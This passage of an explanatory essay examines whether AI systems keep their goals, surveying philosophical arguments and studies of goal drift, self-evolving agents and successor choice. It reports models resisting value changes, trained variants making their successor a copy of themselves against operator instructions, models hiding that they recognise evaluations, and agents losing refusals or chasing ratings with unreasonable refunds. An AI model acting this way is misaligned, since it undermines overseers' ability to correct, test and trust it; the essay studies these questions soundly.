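where $W(a)$ is the number of people whose suffering the action would relieve if there are no souls. Suppose the AI can build a church that would save 1,000 souls or a hospital that would relieve 100 people, neither building does the other's job, and one soul counts the same as one person. The AI prefers the hospital once the probability of souls falls below one in eleven. It has changed its plans in response to evidence, as it should, and its final goal has stayed the same throughout.

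This works because the programmers thought of the possibility that souls don't exist. They can't list every discovery that might matter, since some would need concepts nobody has yet. De Blanc suggests a partial solution in which programmers state the goal for one model and a procedure translates it into many others before they switch the AI on. But the programmers still have to describe the family of models, and the true model may lie outside it.

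Totschnig asks what we would do today if someone told us to pursue a goal that mentioned phlogiston or the aether, substances that earlier scientists believed in. We could read the instruction as its writers understood it, but then nobody could carry it out. Or we could ask what they would have wanted if they had known what we know, which is a matter of judgement, much like interpreting an old constitution. A catch-all clause telling the AI to do what its makers would have wanted requires the same judgement. It might still be the best clause available, but it relies on the AI judging well.

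In his 2014 paper, Tegmark listed physical goals that he expected to stay well defined, including the computing capacity of the universe, the AI's ability to predict the future, and the fraction of matter in the form of a particular organism, such as humans or the bacterium *E. coli*. He also considered the amount of consciousness, but doubted that ten billion people in unbearable pain would be better than nine billion happy ones.

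Totschnig thinks even physical definitions are less secure than that. Scientists define the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in a tiny fraction of a second, so the definition relies on theories about light, vacuums and time. If those theories turn out to be confused, so does the goal. De Blanc's thermostat-like agent also has a goal about a physical quantity, and it still has a crisis. Yet people kept measuring temperature through the quantum revolution, and carpentry didn't change when scientists adopted the present definition of the metre in 1983. A term can remain useful after scientists drop its old definition, as long as something in the new theory does nearly the same job.

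### Can an AI decide that its goal is not worth having?

Totschnig goes further than Tegmark and argues that a general AI, one that understands the world and itself as broadly as people do, may well come to revise its final goal. Part of his argument is about meaning. Following the philosopher Steve Petersen, he asks whether something still counts as a paperclip once a machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might clip it, into paperclips. An AI that concluded such an object isn't a paperclip would leave most of the universe alone. Defenders of Bostrom's view could say that the AI still has the same goal and merely understands it better. Totschnig replies that this doesn't much help people who wanted to control the result, because they can't predict how an AI with a very different worldview will understand their words.

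The other part is about whether the AI would accept a goal that it fully understands. Totschnig argues that such an AI would know that a goal has force only because it serves some value. It would ask what value its own goal serves, and a goal that served none would be "irrelevant and moot". Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an agent's own will. Totschnig holds that, on each of these views, we should expect the AI to change its original goal once it finds its values in that source.

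Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but it seems to skip a step. An AI could know what people mean by a worthless goal and not care whether its own goal is worthless. And if every goal needs a value behind it, the chain has to end somewhere, so he would have to explain why it can't end with the AI's original goal. His argument is more persuasive for an AI that already cares about having good reasons for what it does. A system that learned to reason from human writing might care about this, but that would be because of how people made it, not because of intelligence in general.

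Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, reached a more moderate verdict in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). He tested Omohundro's and Bostrom's theory against Tegmark's physics challenge, the messiness of human motives, goals that refer to themselves, and moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, which an AI might then discover. He found these criticisms "far from conclusive", but reason enough to treat the theory's predictions with caution. He still considered it the only framework available for predicting what an AI would want. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) defended the standard argument for AI risk against the objection that it uses the word "intelligence" ambiguously.

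Hanson has a simpler objection to the comparison with children. In his book, Tegmark discusses treating AIs as our descendants and asks how we could be sure that such "robot-children" had really adopted our values and weren't just pretending. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, Hanson jokes that his own children have never assured him of this, and that he will now demand rigorous proof of their absolute loyalty. Parents have always left the world to people whose values they couldn't guarantee, and few of them consider this a catastrophe.

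Tegmark can reply that an AI, unlike a child, might outgrow its makers within days. Hanson doubts that too. He says that technology has mostly improved gradually, that leading teams have usually been only modestly ahead, and that Tegmark offers little beyond a suspicion that simple, powerful AI designs are waiting to be found. If Hanson is right about the pace, people would have time to notice an AI's goals changing and do something about it, as parents do with teenagers. But if a single AI pulled far ahead within days, people would need a guarantee beforehand that its goals wouldn't change, which parents have never had with their children.

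## Do today's AI systems keep or lose the goals they are given?

Nobody can yet test whether an AI keeps the goals its makers gave it as it becomes far smarter than they are, so researchers have measured smaller changes. They mostly study language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, and agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. An agent might drift from its instructions during one long task, or change as it learns from experience or rewrites its own tools and memory. When a new model replaces an old one, the new one may have different goals.

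A change in goals from one generation of AI to the next is closest to what Tegmark worries about, provided the old AI builds the new one. An agent that rewrites parts of itself is a smaller case of the same thing. Goal drift within a single task is the least similar, because the model doesn't get smarter while it works, but it is the easiest to measure.

### Drift during one long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, goals that called for different stocks. The model then received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about more successful rivals, which pushed it towards the other goal but never told it to switch. The drift score measured how far the share of its budget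 put into stocks that suited its assigned goal fell below the share in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2, and the highest possible score was 1.

All four models drifted when the instructions merely stated the goal. With profit as the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. A few extra sentences telling the models that profit was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift, so they had probably read the shorter instruction as allowing other considerations. That makes the result weaker evidence for Tegmark's hint that smarter minds change their goals more. The messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be, so they seem to have worked partly by strengthening motives the models already had.

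The more capable models did better in a harder test. Arike and colleagues told each model to pursue profit for a while as an instrumental goal, then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought in 240 runs, some of which began with 64 rounds of pursuing profit, though it sometimes kept a few high-emission stocks it should have sold. GPT-4o mini, the weakest performer, drifted substantially after just 16 rounds.

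To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-chasing rounds with meaningless text of the same length. The models drifted much less, which suggests that length alone was not the problem. The researchers then restored the rounds but swapped the model's own replies for random strings, and drift rose as the number of these replies grew. The models seemed to be copying whatever pattern of behaviour filled their context, the text available to them as they work. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, the models did stop acting on the assigned goal, but more from repeating a pattern than from any new insight.

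In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When explicitly told to maximise profit, these models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. They did worse when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction. Some models that reason before answering worked out the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of the test.

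One result could be mistaken for goal-content integrity. Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched to the new goal. The models that kept pursuing profit may have been holding to the old goal, or they may have failed to detect the edit. The second explanation seems more likely for Qwen, which had also adopted a goal from another model's record that conflicted with its own instructions.

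Drift isn't always bad. In another simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents running a hospital's emergency queue to put insured patients first, then pressed them to put the sickest first. Many people would prefer an agent that gave in.

Newer and more capable models mostly kept their goals better in these experiments, contrary to the Lego analogy. Greater intelligence may not be the reason, because developers also work to make each new model follow instructions through long tasks.

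### Agents that change themselves

The results are more worrying for agents that learn as they work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that update their own model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they use to do a job). One coding agent worked through programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use. When it had these notes available, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The proportion of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, even though the notes came from ordinary programming work and the language model had not changed.

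A customer service agent changed more suddenly. It behaved stably for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. It learned to connect refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety score had collapsed. In a medical example that Shao and colleagues wrote by hand, an agent whose memory recorded past successes from reassuring people told a user who had been shot to try breathing deeply.

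Changing the workflow had a similar effect. An automatic procedure spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for coding problems, and the agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The improved workflow seemed harmless because it only produced three answers and combined them. But the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

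Shao and colleagues also tested models that trained on problems the models had made up themselves. All of these models became less safe, and the decline was gradual in the two that the researchers tracked over time. Safety declined even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original score.

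*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same decline in agents that learned from harmless experience, in experiments of up to 800 steps. Learning from examples of refusals made the agents safer, but it also made them refuse too many harmless requests.

These experiments are evidence that the agents lost something people wanted them to keep, but it is harder to attribute the loss to greater intelligence. Self-training is supposed to make a model more capable, so ability and safety could be connected there, but the training could equally have changed both. In the memory and workflow experiments, the underlying model stayed as intelligent as before.

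A simpler explanation is how these systems choose which changes to keep. An agent tries a change, something scores the result, and the change stays if the score is good. If the score measures only task success, a change that makes the agent less careful will stay whenever carelessness helps. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as one possible mechanism and does not assume that usefulness and safety must conflict. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "intent drift" for successive updates that move an agent's priorities away from its intended goals. For instance, a research agent might come to favour producing publishable findings over checking whether they hold up. The paper cautions that its observations alone do not show drift building up across updates.

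The experiments don't test Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, because changes were kept based on a task score or a customer's rating, and nobody asked the agent whether the changes would serve its present goals.

The coding agent had not entirely lost its caution, either. When Shao and colleagues told it to treat its memories only as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. This differs from outgrowing Lego, because a teenager doesn't usually become keen on it again after being reminded to think independently.

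### Do larger models resist having their values changed?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) gives some evidence that more capable models are less willing to accept new values. The researchers took pairs of outcomes, noted which one a model preferred, and measured how much the model valued a future in which that preference had reversed. They then calculated how closely this value tracked the severity of the reversal. Larger models were less accepting of such changes.

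This result supports the view that models protect their goals rather than lose them, and it comes closest among these studies to testing how ability affects willingness to change. But it concerns preferences that models express, and the researchers say it does not show present models actively resisting changes. Size may also affect the measurement, since if a small model answers almost at random, it won't show a clear dislike of anything, including changes to its values. Arike and colleagues note that some models have also acted to keep their values from being retrained.

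*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines what a model would do if it could influence its successor. Base models left the successor to the human operator in 96% of cases and made it a continuation of themselves in 4%. The researchers also trained variants with different ideas of what they were. Among the variants, one that identified with its model family made the successor its own continuation in 48% of cases, one that identified with a goal in 44%, and one that identified with its preferences in 43%, although this went against the operator's instruction.

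The results from the trained variants support the idea that an AI might try to pass itself on, and for the variant that identified with a goal, this comes close to protecting the goal. Training in self-concept caused this behaviour, since the comparison was not between weaker and stronger models. The base models' 96% is not evidence that AIs either lose or protect their goals. These models left the decision to people, which is roughly what researchers who favour corrigibility would want, but this doesn't show that a successor would keep any particular goal.

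### How far has self-improvement come?

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, but people still direct most of it. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end. Parts of the work had become automated, but humans remained involved.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites a report that AI writes over 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind, and that about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

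In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He seems to have meant something looser than Good and Tegmark did, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the October report. The News International describes the approach as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve later systems. Such help could matter a great deal without speeding up the whole process much, for example if people still had to wait for large experiments to finish. His remarks are also more recent than the report, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

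Goal retention depends on who chooses the new model's goals. A company can hand almost all its programming to AI and still choose the training data and the behaviour it rewards. If Gemini 4 behaves differently from Gemini 3, Google's choices are the obvious explanation, and there is no need to suppose that the older model outgrew its goals. Tegmark's worry would apply more directly if AI systems made those choices themselves and people could no longer check them.

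### Can a test reveal a final goal?

Even a perfect record of what an AI does would leave its final goal uncertain. Arike and colleagues deliberately studied behaviour without making claims about the models' internal workings, and they tested only goals that came from written instructions. A model that follows such instructions may do so because training has given it the final goal of being helpful, in which case maximising the fund's profit was only an instrumental goal. A model that gave in to the stakeholders' emails may have kept the same final goal throughout and changed only its assessment of who needed help.

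The same problem affects the studies of self-changing agents. A model that refuses to write harmful code might care about the people it could hurt, or it might have learned to recognise requests that call for a refusal. If it later refuses less often, it has lost something much closer to a human goal in the first case than in the second, but researchers can't tell from the refusal rate which case they are seeing.

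Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, no longer Anthropic's strongest model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model that knows researchers are testing it for goal drift could act loyal to its assigned goals until the test ends.

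Suspicion could also raise a model's drift score. A model that recognises the investment fund as imaginary may choose stocks less carefully. So a drift score, whether low or high, doesn't prove how well the model would keep to its goal when something real was at stake.

Watching models in actual use avoids some of this, but that is becoming harder too. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the AI Security Institute said its pre-release tests indicated that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. Developers typically have one AI review another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. A hidden change of goal might show up in that reasoning before it affected the AI's actions, but only if the AI still wrote down what it was really considering.
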